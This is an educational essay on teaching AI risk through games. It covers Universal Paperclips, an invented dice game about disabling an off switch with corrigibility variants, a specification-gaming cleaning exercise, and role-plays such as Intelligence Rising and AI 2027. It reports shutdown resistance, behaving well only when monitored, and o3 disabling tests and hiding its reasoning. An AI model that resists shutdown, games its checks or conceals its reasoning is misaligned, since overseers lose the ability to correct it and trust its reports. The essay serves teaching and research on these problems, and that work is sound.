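Exponential growth explains the surprise. If the explored share doubled once a minute, the display would first move about 47 minutes before the end and reach 1% with less than seven minutes to go. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces a late screen showing 0.0066% explored, which looks like the very beginning but is only 14 doublings from 100%. Someone who has watched this happen has good reason to doubt that it is safe to wait while a fast-growing quantity is still small.

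50 Years of Text Games explains that Lantz wrote extra code to overwrite the digits on the screen at the very end of the game. Ordinary JavaScript numbers keep only about 16 significant digits, so the counter could not otherwise show a single clip being added to a 56-digit total.

Growth in the game is less smooth than in this calculation. Brindle mentions bottlenecks and long waits, and a player who picks the wrong upgrades may have to leave the game running for days. He says this is hardly the runaway growth that believers in a technological "singularity" expect. Players can learn from the counter what exponential growth is like, but not whether AI will grow that way.

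### Does the player learn what it is like to be the machine?

Lantz has made two claims about what players experience. He told Wired that an addictive game gives first-hand experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". In an email to GamesBeat for *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, he went further, saying that players find out how it feels to be a "disembodied intelligence" ruthlessly pursuing such a goal. Many players recognise the human state of mind described in the first claim, but it is much harder to establish that this state resembles a machine's.

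Yudkowsky supported the game in the same Wired article. He thought its plot took liberties but its basic picture of a superintelligence was probably right. He liked that the AI builds the HypnoDrones but doesn't release them until it is ready, and that there is no long war with the humans "because the AI is smarter than that". According to 50 Years of Text Games, he also praised the game for helping people understand what it's like to be something very unlike a human.

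Yudkowsky's approval shows that the game matches a theory he already held. That is useful to a teacher who wants to present the theory accurately, but he had not tested any players. The game also differs in an important way from his own use of the paperclip example. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* records that many people took the example to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, whereas Yudkowsky has since said he intended it as a lesson about a failure of "inner alignment", in which people give the AI some other goal and it ends up pursuing one that nobody chose. The game's first screen has a "Make Paperclip" button, so players are likely to conclude that the danger lies in giving a foolish order.

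Schmalzer gives the most careful account of what the player and the machine have in common. He borrows a distinction between a game's "system" (its rules) and its "guise" (the fiction laid over them). In most games the two are very different. Super Mario Bros. runs on calculations, but its guise is a plumber in a magical kingdom. In Universal Paperclips the guise is also a computer, so the player and the fictional machine both make paperclips because the same rule requires it.

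To explain why players go along with this, Schmalzer draws on Natasha Dow Schüll's research on slot machines. Gamblers told her about a "machine zone", a trance in which worries and even awareness of their bodies fade. Schmalzer thinks clicker games produce something similar with their steady rhythm and constantly rising numbers. The game also requires less and less input as it goes on. It becomes hard to say who is playing when the numbers keep rising while the player is in another room, still thinking about them.

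He then qualifies the argument by pointing out that the buttons and written labels are there because a human needs them. A real machine wouldn't read its own production figures off a screen. The display gives players access to the machine's world by translating it for people, but that translation also hides the machine's thinking from them.

The qualification counts against Lantz's stronger claim, and so do the players' reports. Brindle felt fear and grief as he took the machine apart, and slowed down to savour the final clicks. The paperclip maximiser would have felt neither emotion and had no reason to slow down. Players also have motives that the machine lacks, such as curiosity about the next upgrade, and they can close the browser. But they share the machine's incentives. They know from their own choices why it would cure cancer and then release the drones, and a teacher can build on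 that without claiming that anyone has felt what an AI feels. Separate research examines whether imagining oneself in another's position leads to accurate beliefs about them.

A second difficulty is that players may be too absorbed to reflect on what they are doing. Lantz compares playing a game to looking at a painting, where the viewer becomes completely absorbed but can also step back and notice how looking works. He hopes players will likewise notice how they pursue a goal. If the machine zone is as deep as Schüll's gamblers describe, though, they probably won't do so during play. They would have to reflect after they stop, and many won't.

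### AI, capitalism or games

Many players thought the game was about something other than AI risk. Rhizome's essay calls Bostrom's thought experiment a horror story about accumulation and criticizes him for examining the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it. A critic quoted in 50 Years of Text Games found the parallel with capitalism hard to escape, arguing that financial markets are already an intelligence that nobody controls and are subjecting the planet to the logic of profit. Others thought the game was about games themselves. The writer of How-To Geek's *A Clicker Game About Paperclips Changed How I Think About Gaming* stopped looking down on simple games after playing it. Emanuel Maiberg, in VICE, considered whether the point was that clickers, all video games, or capitalism are pointless, and admitted that he didn't know.

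The rules can partly settle whether the game is about capitalism or AI. In the first stage, the player runs a firm, cutting prices, advertising, trading shares, taking over a rival called Global Fasteners and buying a full monopoly. If the game ended there, the capitalist reading would be at least as good as the one about AI.

Releasing the HypnoDrones distinguishes the paperclip machine from a company that exists for profit, because afterwards there is no money. A company needs customers and would be ruined by a step that did away with them all. The machine takes that step as soon as it can, since customers were only a way of paying for wire. In the ending, the factories are melted down for a last handful of paperclips, which an owner who wanted to accumulate wealth would not do, but which is the correct move for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

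The capitalist reading still holds in the second and third stages, however, because the player keeps reinvesting clips to produce more clips, which is very close to what critics of capitalism mean by accumulation for its own sake. Brindle's essay suggests how the two readings fit together. He argues that markets, governments and media companies, which people set up to serve some purpose, can each end up optimising for a result their designers would find repulsive. On this view, a company and a paperclip maximiser are examples of the same problem, though they differ in what they maximise and, as the disappearance of money from the game shows, in whether they still need people.

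None of the rules in Universal Paperclips contradict the reading that it is about games. For instance, the option to start again with a bonus is a standard feature of clickers. This reading is also compatible with the one about AI, since Lantz bases his case for the orthogonality thesis on how people play clickers.

The game takes several hours, so students with a single lesson will see only the pricing, the advertising and perhaps the first gifts. They could fairly conclude that the game is about business. How-To Geek's writer, who warns readers that the article gives away nearly the whole game, still describes the AI's goal as making paperclips and selling them for profit. Students need to get past the HypnoDrones to see that profit was never the goal. A teacher without time for that can show the later screens or start the class from a game saved near the end of the first stage.

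### Reach

Wired reported that 450,000 people played Universal Paperclips, a free game made of text and buttons, in its first 11 days, and that most of them finished it. Finishing matters because much of the game's argument is in its ending. By comparison, very few of Project Basilisk's first players had finished it after a day.

The number is not evidence of learning. Maiberg played until two in the morning and woke at four wanting to click again, but he doesn't say in his article what the game is about. The rules that kept him playing work just as well without any philosophy. Cookie Clicker also went viral, so a game of this kind can become popular without teaching players about its subject.

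One comment in *The unclicked life is not worth living So crates* (2019), a MetaFilter discussion, shows that a player can finish the game and still be unsure what it was for. The commenter had kept reading that the game was secretly very deep and had an incredible twist, and assumed they had missed something. They were relieved to learn that the twist was destroying reality to make more paperclips. They had followed the whole plot, but their comment doesn't mention intelligence, goals or AI. Wired's figure doesn't show how many of the 450,000 were in the same position, because nobody tested whether they had understood more than the plot.

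## Writing rules that make harmful behaviour follow from the goal

A designer who wants players to understand why a machine would do harm has to make the harmful move the one that scores, as Universal Paperclips does with the HypnoDrones. In a weaker game, players would draw an event card that reads "The AI turns against its makers", and they would learn that the designer expected this but not why it would happen.

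A designer can test a set of rules before anyone plays by removing the story, leaving only the moves and the points, and asking whether someone trying to score would still make the harmful move. The designer then removes whatever that move earns and asks again. If the answer changes from yes to no, the harm follows from the goal. Otherwise, something else in the game is producing it.

### A ten-turn game about an off switch

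The game below is meant to teach that an agent can resist being switched off without wanting to survive for its own sake. It is an invented illustration, not a published exercise, and nobody has tried it with a class. Players need a pencil, paper and a ten-sided die.

1. The player is a machine, and its score is the number of paperclips it makes in ten turns.
2. On each turn the machine either makes 10 clips or disables its off switch, which takes the whole turn.
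3. After each turn the player rolls the die. On a 1, people switch the machine off and the game ends, but the clips already made still count.
4. Once the machine has disabled the switch, the player stops rolling, starting with that same turn.

A machine that makes clips every turn always makes 10 on the first. It has a 90% chance of still being on for the second turn and an 81% chance for the third, so on average it makes 10 clips, then 9, then 8.1, and so on. Over ten turns the sum is 10 × (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1, or about 65 clips. A machine that disables the switch first makes nothing on that turn and 10 clips on each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Making clips once and then disabling the switch yields 82 on average, so it is better to disable the switch on the first turn.

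Players earn no points for still being switched on at the end. The roll after the tenth turn doesn't affect the score, and a player who notices this has understood much of the lesson.

Shortening the game provides the second half of the test.

| Turns in the game | Expected clips if the machine always produces | Clips if it disables the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 20 |
| 5 | 41 | 40 |
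| 6 | 47 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 90 |
| 20 | 88 | 190 |

With five turns or fewer, disabling the switch loses the machine more than it saves, so a machine with the same goal leaves it alone. Likewise, a player who reaches the sixth turn of a ten-turn game with the switch still working has only five turns left and no longer has a reason to disable it.

A small class may miss all this through luck. About 39% of machines that always produce will avoid a 1 on the nine rolls that matter and score 100, which is more than any machine that disabled its switch can score. If four teams play once each, the class may well decide that leaving the switch alone is best. The teacher should pool at least twenty runs, whose average will usually fall between 50 and 80, or work out the expected score on the board.

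### Changing one rule at a time

Suppose people notice an attempt to disable the switch with probability q, and end the game if they do. A machine that tries it on the first turn can then expect 90 × (1 − q) clips, which is more than 65 only if q is below about 0.28. A second roll of the ten-sided die can decide whether people notice. If they notice on a 1 or 2, disabling the switch is still the better choice, with an average of 72 clips. If they also notice on a 3, the average drops to 63 and the machine should leave the switch alone.

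This variant teaches that monitoring can change a machine's behaviour without changing its goal. The teacher can announce that an inspector will catch any attempt to disable the switch on the first two turns but will be out of the room for the third. The best plan is to make clips on the first two turns and disable the switch on the third, for an average of about 76. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusion about safety tests. If a system plans ahead, can tell a test from real use and has goals that concern only real use, its good behaviour in the test is no evidence of what it will do later.

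Players often suggest giving the machine a more modest goal. Suppose it only has to reach 30 clips, and extra clips are worthless. A machine that just produces needs three turns and must get through two rolls, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A machine that disables the switch first is certain to succeed. It has seven turns to spare, so using one on the switch doesn't stop it from reaching 30 clips.

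A modest goal therefore makes the machine more cautious but doesn't remove the incentive. If people might notice the attempt, disabling now is worthwhile only when q is below 0.19. A goal of 10 clips does remove the incentive, because the machine finishes before the first roll. So the size of the goal matters less than whether a shutdown could still interfere with it.

Of the three changes, the third looks most like a solution. When people switch the machine off, the teacher adds to its score the clips it would have made in the remaining turns. Always producing now scores 100 whatever the die roll, while disabling the switch still scores 90, so the machine leaves the switch alone and works as hard as before. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, which researchers call utility indifference, in 2010.

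### Why credit for lost clips is fragile

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested a simple form of utility indifference in two almost identical model games. In the first, the machine lost slightly by avoiding the situation in which people could switch it off, so it didn't avoid it. In the second, it gained slightly by avoiding that situation, so it did. Carey thought the second game was just as realistic, because a machine might find another use for the parts of its off switch.

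Players can see this if the switch contains enough wire for 15 clips. A machine that takes the switch apart on the first turn then finishes with 105 clips, compared with 100 if it leaves the switch alone. The credit removed the machine's reason to avoid a shutdown, but the machine had left the switch alone only because disabling it took a turn.

The size of the credit matters too. If the teacher gives 12 clips for every lost turn, the machine earns more off than on, and players will soon ask whether they may press their own switch. Shutting down after the first turn would earn them 118 clips. In Carey's version, a machine with a large reward for shutting down does so even when it is working properly, so it is safe but useless. A credit of 8 clips avoids both problems, because leaving the switch alone then yields about 93 clips and the machine still earns more by running (10 clips a turn)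 than by being off (8).

The workable range, from just over 7 clips to 10, exists only because disabling the switch uses up a turn. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which interfering with the shutdown button has no downside of its own. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably stop people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is pressed will press it itself, so the designer has no margin for error.

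In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for a machine that shuts down on request, has no reason to press its own shutdown button, and otherwise does its job. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), they proved that their own candidate designs failed one of their five criteria, and they called the problem wide open.

Some of the other scoring methods researchers have tried also fit on the same sheet of paper. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes "ignorance", in which the machine acts as if it will never be shut down. A player who assumes that nobody will ever roll a 1 expects 100 clips from producing and 90 from disabling the switch, the same comparison as with full credit. According to the review, Armstrong proved the two ideas equivalent in a certain sense. They also share a weakness, because the ignorant machine would still take the switch apart for its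 wire.

A later proposal, causal indifference, does better on that point. The machine judges each plan twice, once as if people had told it to carry on and once as if they had told it to stop, and in the second case it incurs a penalty for not stopping. Scrapping the switch gains 5 clips in the first case but triggers the penalty in the second. *Human Control* (2023) proves that for some size of penalty the machine obeys shutdown instructions, provided that its plans keep the human vigilant and certain other conditions hold.

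Another approach is to make the machine neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained on small grid-based games, partly by judging each agent on how well it did for the length of run it got. In the paper game, this means dividing the machine's clips by the most it could have made in the turns it was on. A machine that always produces scores 100% however soon people switch it off, while one that disables the switch scores 90%.

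Thorstad objects that this neutrality hurts performance. In one of his examples, an agent with two steps left can gain three more and reach extra coins. The neutral agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and would do so however many coins the long run offered. He calls such a loss of performance a "safety tax" and thinks people should find out how likely dangerous resistance is before they accept it. A class can test the objection by offering the player ten extra turns that everyone wants the machine to have, then checking whether the scoring gives the player any reason to accept them.

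### People who press the switch for a reason

In every version so far, a die roll decides whether people switch off the machine, so they are as likely to switch off one that is doing well as one that is doing badly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on that assumption.

The robot's goal in the game is to do whatever is good for a particular human, but it isn't sure what that is. When it considers an action, it can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

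If the human decides at random whether to switch the robot off, waiting for her decision is never the robot's best choice. When the robot expects its action to be good, asking her only adds a chance that she will block it, and when it expects the action to be bad, switching itself off is safer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to lightning, since the robot learns nothing from either about whether its plan is good.

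The result changes if she presses the switch only when the action would be bad for her. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, while waiting is worth 7 because she will stop the robot in the bad cases. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working, even though it gets no credit for lost work.

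The paper game can include this with ten slips of paper. Seven say that people want the clips, so each clip scores +1, and three say that the clips are harmful, so each clip scores −1. The teacher draws a slip without showing it to the player. Instead of using the die, the teacher checks the slip once, after the first turn, and switches the machine off if the clips are harmful. A machine that leaves the switch alone scores an average of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10, or 67. A machine that disables the switch first makes 90 clips whether or not they are harmful, and scores an average of 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 90, or 36.

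In this variant, the teacher may also misread the slip and do the opposite of what it requires. The player should still leave the switch alone until the chance of a mistake reaches about 34%, but a player who is certain that people want the clips should disable it once that chance passes 11%. The more confident the machine is about what people want, the less human error it takes to make disabling the switch worthwhile.

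Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the human first communicates a preference. If she is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But designers can't add as much uncertainty as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use to them.

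Carey raised a more serious problem: the machine may be sure of something false. In his model, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's formula for what people value. A machine with the faulty formula expects a good result if it keeps running, whatever the human says, so it ignores an order to shut down. To reproduce this, the teacher can give one player a sheet that falsely states that all ten slips are good. Following the rules exactly would then lead that player to disable the switch whenever the teacher seemed at all careless.

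The obvious remedy, an off switch that the machine can't overrule, worked in Carey's model until the machine had a way to avoid the switch altogether. He concluded that an off switch shouldn't depend on people's other precautions having worked, because they need it most when those precautions have failed.

Thorstad is more optimistic. He argues that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, and that a machine with any concern for human preferences would take it seriously. He compares such a machine to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. He says anyone who expects a machine to resist in a catastrophe has to explain why it would be so confused about people's wishes, or so indifferent to them. Carey's reversed sign is one possible explanation, but his paper doesn't show that real systems are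 likely to contain such an error.

### Would other goals have the same effect?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in many simple environments, the result doesn't depend on paperclips. Players can see how the argument works with four playing cards. They mark four places on a table as "off", A, B and C, then shuffle cards numbered 1 to 4 and deal one to each place. The machine goes to the place with the highest card and stays there.

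Each deal represents a different goal. The highest card lands on "off" in a quarter of deals, so in the other three-quarters the machine has a reason to avoid being off. The share of goals that favour "off" shrinks as more places are added where the machine can stay on. The theorems apply to the different ways of dealing out any set of values. Under certain conditions, at least as many deals favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, and "off" is usually a single option.

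The conditions are strict. The machine must act optimally in a world with a limited number of states, all of which it can observe, and the main result on shutdown applies to a machine that maximizes its average reward over the very long run. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal rather than choosing one at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reverses the result by replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. A card game could show this by dealing one card to each of twelve places, nine marked "asleep" and three marked A, B and C. The highest card would land on "asleep" in three-quarters of deals, so most goals would favour going to sleep.

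A defender of the theorem could reply that a clever machine would treat those nine places as a single state, but that would mean counting states was never a good guide to what the machine would do. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast about real AI. It doesn't affect the ten-turn game, which works out the consequences of one stated goal and doesn't count goals, but it does limit how far players can generalise from paperclips.

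Thorstad also points out that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The teacher can add a second goal to the game by deducting points for disabling the switch, with the size of the deduction representing how much the machine values obeying people. In the ten-turn game, a deduction of 25 is enough to stop the machine from disabling the switch. With twenty turns it has to be more than 100, and with a hundred turns about 890.

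The machine gives obedience the same weight in the long game as in the short one, but it has more to gain by disobeying. Thorstad calls a similar possibility "rapid swamping", where a machine could achieve so much of one goal that the gain would outweigh even the harm of disempowering humanity. He doesn't think anyone has shown that engineers will build such machines. The variant supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that a little concern for people is enough when the stakes are small, but that the amount needed grows as the stakes rise.

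### Scoring only the dirt a camera can see

The machine in the switch game counts clips correctly, and the problem is that clips are its only goal. Teaching specification gaming requires a different exercise, in which the score is a poor measure of what people want. The exercise below is also invented and takes about fifteen minutes.

The teacher scatters twelve balls of paper and a newspaper on a table, stands a phone at one end with every ball in view of its camera, and puts a bin in the far corner of the room. Each team plays a cleaning robot and has six moves. A move means handling one object once, and a robot can carry only one ball to the bin at a time. Players may touch anything on the table. At the end, the teacher takes a photograph without adjusting the phone. The team with the fewest balls in the photograph wins, and ties go to the team that used fewer moves.

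A team that cleans honestly puts six of the twelve balls in the bin, and the other six appear in the photograph. A team that spreads the newspaper over the balls, or turns the phone to face the wall, needs only one move, and no balls appear in its photograph. Afterwards the teacher counts the balls that aren't in the bin and finds six for the honest team and all twelve for each of the winning teams.

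The teacher shouldn't mention the phone or hint that cheating is possible, because players should find the easiest way to score themselves. Then the class can write one rule against whatever just happened and play again. If they forbid touching the phone, someone will use the newspaper. If they also forbid covering the balls, someone may drag the table out of shot. Counting the balls in the bin works much better, so the class learns that people can improve a bad measure as well as add rules against exploiting it.

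AI systems have found similar tricks. Thorstad mentions a program in a simulated garden that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Kovařík and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of its attempts. It learned instead to look as though it was grasping the object.

The best case to use after the exercise is more recent. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had "solved" a difficult programming task by disabling the tests meant to check its work. The tests did the same job as the phone on the table. OpenAI then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed its deception, but the model eventually learned to hide the signs and the bad behaviour continued.

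A third round can imitate that. Each team writes down its plan before playing and loses three points if the plan mentions hiding or covering anything. Plans will probably become vaguer ("tidy the area around the camera") while the phone still ends up facing the wall. The comparison is inexact because players know they are cheating, whereas the penalty could have changed what the model wrote without the model intending to deceive anyone.

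Thorstad doubts that capable language models will misread instructions this badly. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said it would not, for sensible moral reasons. But what a model says it would do is weaker evidence than what it does when its score is at stake. The o3 case shows a model's behaviour in that situation, though nothing in it comes close to a catastrophe.

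### The designer chose the numbers

A sceptical player would be right to say that the switch game is rigged. Its designer chose ten turns and a 10% chance of shutdown each turn because those numbers make disabling the switch the better strategy, so the game proves nothing about real AI. With a 2% chance, a machine that always produced could expect about 91 clips, while one that disabled the switch would still make 90. A designer who wanted a reassuring game could have chosen 2% and left everything else the same.

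The game can show which assumptions produce the result. Kovařík and colleagues defend their simple models by arguing that stating assumptions makes the unrealistic ones easier to notice, but they warn against treating a result about the model as a result about the world. In one of their models, the AI can't tell tests from real use, and running enough tests makes the expected harm as small as anyone likes. A company couldn't safely rely on this result if its AI could recognise even a few real situations.

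The defence works only if players can change the assumptions. They can't test another rule in the Civilization mod, but they can in a paper game. After the first round, each team should change one rule and write down what it expects to happen before playing again. A team whose change makes the machine leave its switch alone must then name the assumption it dropped. Perhaps the machine no longer had enough time to benefit from disabling the switch, or people pressed the switch for good reasons, or the machine's goal included something besides clips.

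Each of these questions also applies to real systems, and some researchers are already testing current models on them. A teacher who has no time for a second round can give half the class a 10% chance of shutdown and the other half 2%, without telling them that the numbers differ. The two halves will disagree about what a sensible machine does, and can work out why by comparing their rule sheets.

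## Running group role-plays about AI companies, governments and AI systems

In the paper game about an off switch, four rules and a die determine everything that can happen. In a group role-play, people playing governments and AI companies soon try things that no rule covers, such as leaving a clause out of a treaty and hoping the other side won't reread it. In most role-plays about AI, the facilitator running the session decides what happens next, so players learn partly from each other and partly from what the facilitator believes about the world. Anyone judging what a session taught has to distinguish between these two influences.

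### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began as free-form role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events, with 3 to 70 participants each, where people mostly chose their own roles and attempted whatever they liked.

The later game has more structure. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each team has a budget and scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence over others) and cyber power (the ability to attack and defend computer systems). Teams also have AI "talent", which represents researchers.

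A turn represents a year or two and has four steps.

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world.
2. The teams negotiate, together or in private.
3. Each team secretly chooses two policy actions and divides its talent between research projects and products. The actions are open-ended. A government might propose a treaty or set up a spy network, and it commits some of its power or money to the attempt.
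4. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices together, often with dice, then adjusts the scores and announces whatever has become public.

The facilitator resolves all the teams' actions at once, so no team can wait to see whether the others keep their promises. For example, a country that agrees to stop a line of research must decide whether to honour the agreement before it knows what its rival has done.

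Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which each discovery unlocks later ones. In the 2020 version, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project. If each die had a one-in-six chance of success, a company with five units would succeed about 60% of the time and a company with one unit about 17%, so teams have a reason to steal or bomb their rivals' talent. Products earn money, which can attract more talent. Safety research uses the same talent as everything else, so a company that spends a turn on safety makes less progress elsewhere.

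A team can win by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead nobody else can overturn, or by deploying the most advanced kind of AI safely. A die roll decides whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. If the roll fails, everyone loses. The incentives resemble those in the ten-minute classroom race, except that the players can talk, lie and sign treaties.

### A game that ended in Silicon Valley

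The facilitator and three players of one online game published accounts of it. The American team began by proposing a treaty they called the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they negotiated it. Under the treaty, the United States would stop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from researching new AI capabilities, and China would do the same with the technology company Tencent. Safety research would be public.

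The players expected this to freeze the technology tree. At the end of the turn they found that other companies, which the facilitator controlled, were still advancing. China had also been secretly building up its cyber power. An early draft of the treaty had included a Chinese promise not to hack anyone. When the Americans asked for an amended draft, the player leading China left that promise out, and the Americans, under time pressure, signed without noticing.

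China's cyber power then nearly won it the game. The Americans told Alphabet they wouldn't stop it from researching cyber weapons, even though this broke their own treaty. Alphabet instead researched human-level decision-making, which was one step short of AGI. By the time the Americans realized, they had used both their actions for the turn and had about two minutes left.

China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, spending three points of hard power and seven of cyber power. That left Alphabet with one unit of talent, so it had one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's coalition still gained a decisive advantage. After years of safety checks, the coalition successfully deployed an advanced AI and used it to entrench Chinese rule.

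One of the American players wrote that those two minutes taught them, as nothing else had, what kind of mistake might end in catastrophe. They were also disturbed by how easily they had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. A role-play can teach this kind of lesson and a solo game can't, because the player was responding to real people who had reason to distrust them.

But the American team was helpless partly because the rules left it with no actions until the next year, a limit a real president wouldn't face after discovering an illegal AGI project. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. The facilitator wrote afterwards that such a company would hardly have announced that it was breaking the treaty. Without the action limit and the player's misunderstanding, the crisis might not have happened that turn.

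The facilitator, Ross Gruetzemacher, also influenced the attack that decided the game. China's player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. This wasn't improper, because players can't know how the rest of the world will react unless someone tells them.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

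*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest account of any game in this group, and was written by the people who run the game. It draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted nearly 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. The facilitators had written records of 17 games and relied on memory for the rest.

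A 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher, Avin and two co-authors describes several patterns that recurred in the games. Companies raced each other, teams spied on their rivals, countries and companies formed opposing blocs, and policy tended to arrive late. Axios quotes the preprint's finding that companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. The preprint also stresses how much an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

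New facilitators will probably see the same behaviour and can use these observations to prepare for it. For example, a facilitator who expects espionage can decide beforehand what players gain if they steal an AI model.

These role-plays are weaker evidence about AI companies, since the rules encourage some of the players' behaviour. Avin and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that they had made talent scarce to explore competition, and that the resulting tension drove players to be more creative. The victory conditions add to the pressure to compete. In the game that ended in Silicon Valley, the American player realised too late that a Chinese victory was better than everyone losing, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. The player wanted a version that everyone could win together. Nobody can say how much of the racing comes from the scoring until that version has been run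 many times.

The players were also unusual, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in the field or were training for it. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a short set of introductory slides from Intelligence Rising, tells players that the organisers invited them for their background in developing or regulating AI. The study therefore provides little evidence about what the general public would do in the game, and less about what they would learn from it.

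### A player for the AI

In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology that the teams build, but in the AI 2027 tabletop exercise, one player takes the role of the AI. The AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts about AI, based the exercise on its AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, and players can look for others in the exercise.

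Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played with about a dozen people around a conference table. One person played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. A facilitator from the project ran 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months in the game. Adler played the AI, which became more capable every round. The exercise can take six hours or more.

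In one session, the player acting as the AI began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. In other sessions, the player draws from a list of good, bad and mixed goals. The other players don't know the result and have to work out from the AI's behaviour whether they can trust it.

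Drawing the AI's goal at random avoids a problem with the Civilization mod, whose rules made disaster certain unless players prevented it. If the AI might be harmless, a player who wants to shut it down has to argue with players who want its help. But the designers still choose the odds. If five of the six goals on a list are dangerous, players will usually face a dangerous AI, and the facilitator should explain this at the end.

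Adler's roll also made his machine value survival for its own sake, which is closer to the AI in films and isn't necessary for Bostrom's argument. An organiser who wants to teach instrumental convergence could replace that result with a goal such as "complete as much scientific research as possible" and let the player discover why being switched off would interfere with it. A separate difficulty is that people may not be able to play a mind much cleverer than their own.

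The choice of starting point also shapes the result. *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the listing for a 2025 session in Munich, quotes a version that begins in April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman AI programmer and China has already stolen a copy. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, begins in January 2028 with an AI that can work like a remote employee. In the version quoted in the Munich listing, the theft gives the other players less reason to trust China, however the person playing China behaves.

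### Two scenarios with opposite endings

One participant has compared two of these exercises. In the first, the facilitators assumed that the US government was competent and deeply worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the AIs won easily in a scenario where China was the competent and worried government, while the American government and companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality.

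The participant attributes the outcomes to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power, so if talks fail it can accept some risk of losing control of its AI and expect to win the race. China will therefore agree to almost any American deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In the first game China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause, as in the second game, it has little to offer a leading country that doesn't share its fears.

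That argument may be right, and a class could discuss it without playing anything, but each scenario was a single session. One of the project's forecasters thought China could have played more aggressively, and a bolder player might have obtained a deal. China also had little time to recover from a slow opening, because there were only nine months between the start and superintelligence.

The second game also produced a more specific idea, about an AI that wanted power but respected certain ethical limits. American companies missed the problem because they tested it for outrageous behaviour, which it would never have shown. It advised all the important decision-makers and used their quarrels to advance its aims. Even a safety researcher who believes nothing else in the story can investigate whether today's tests would detect a system that seeks influence without behaving outrageously.

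The same game included missile strikes on data centres, which destroyed much of the world's computing power. Each month's new chips from Taiwan then made up a larger share of the total, so Taiwan became more important to both sides, an effect few people would think of from reading a list of risks. The participant noted that a new kind of AI requiring different chips could have the same effect without a war.

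### RAND's crisis exercises

The exercises at RAND, the institute that ran political games in the 1950s, start later in the story and give players little influence over it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, with no preparation required. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor.

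In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The officials hear a briefing, ask questions, and discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. The officials reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do next.

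The first turn was the more instructive because the best response depended on who was responsible for the attack. The players wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan if it was China, but they needed China's help within hours to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. Some players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

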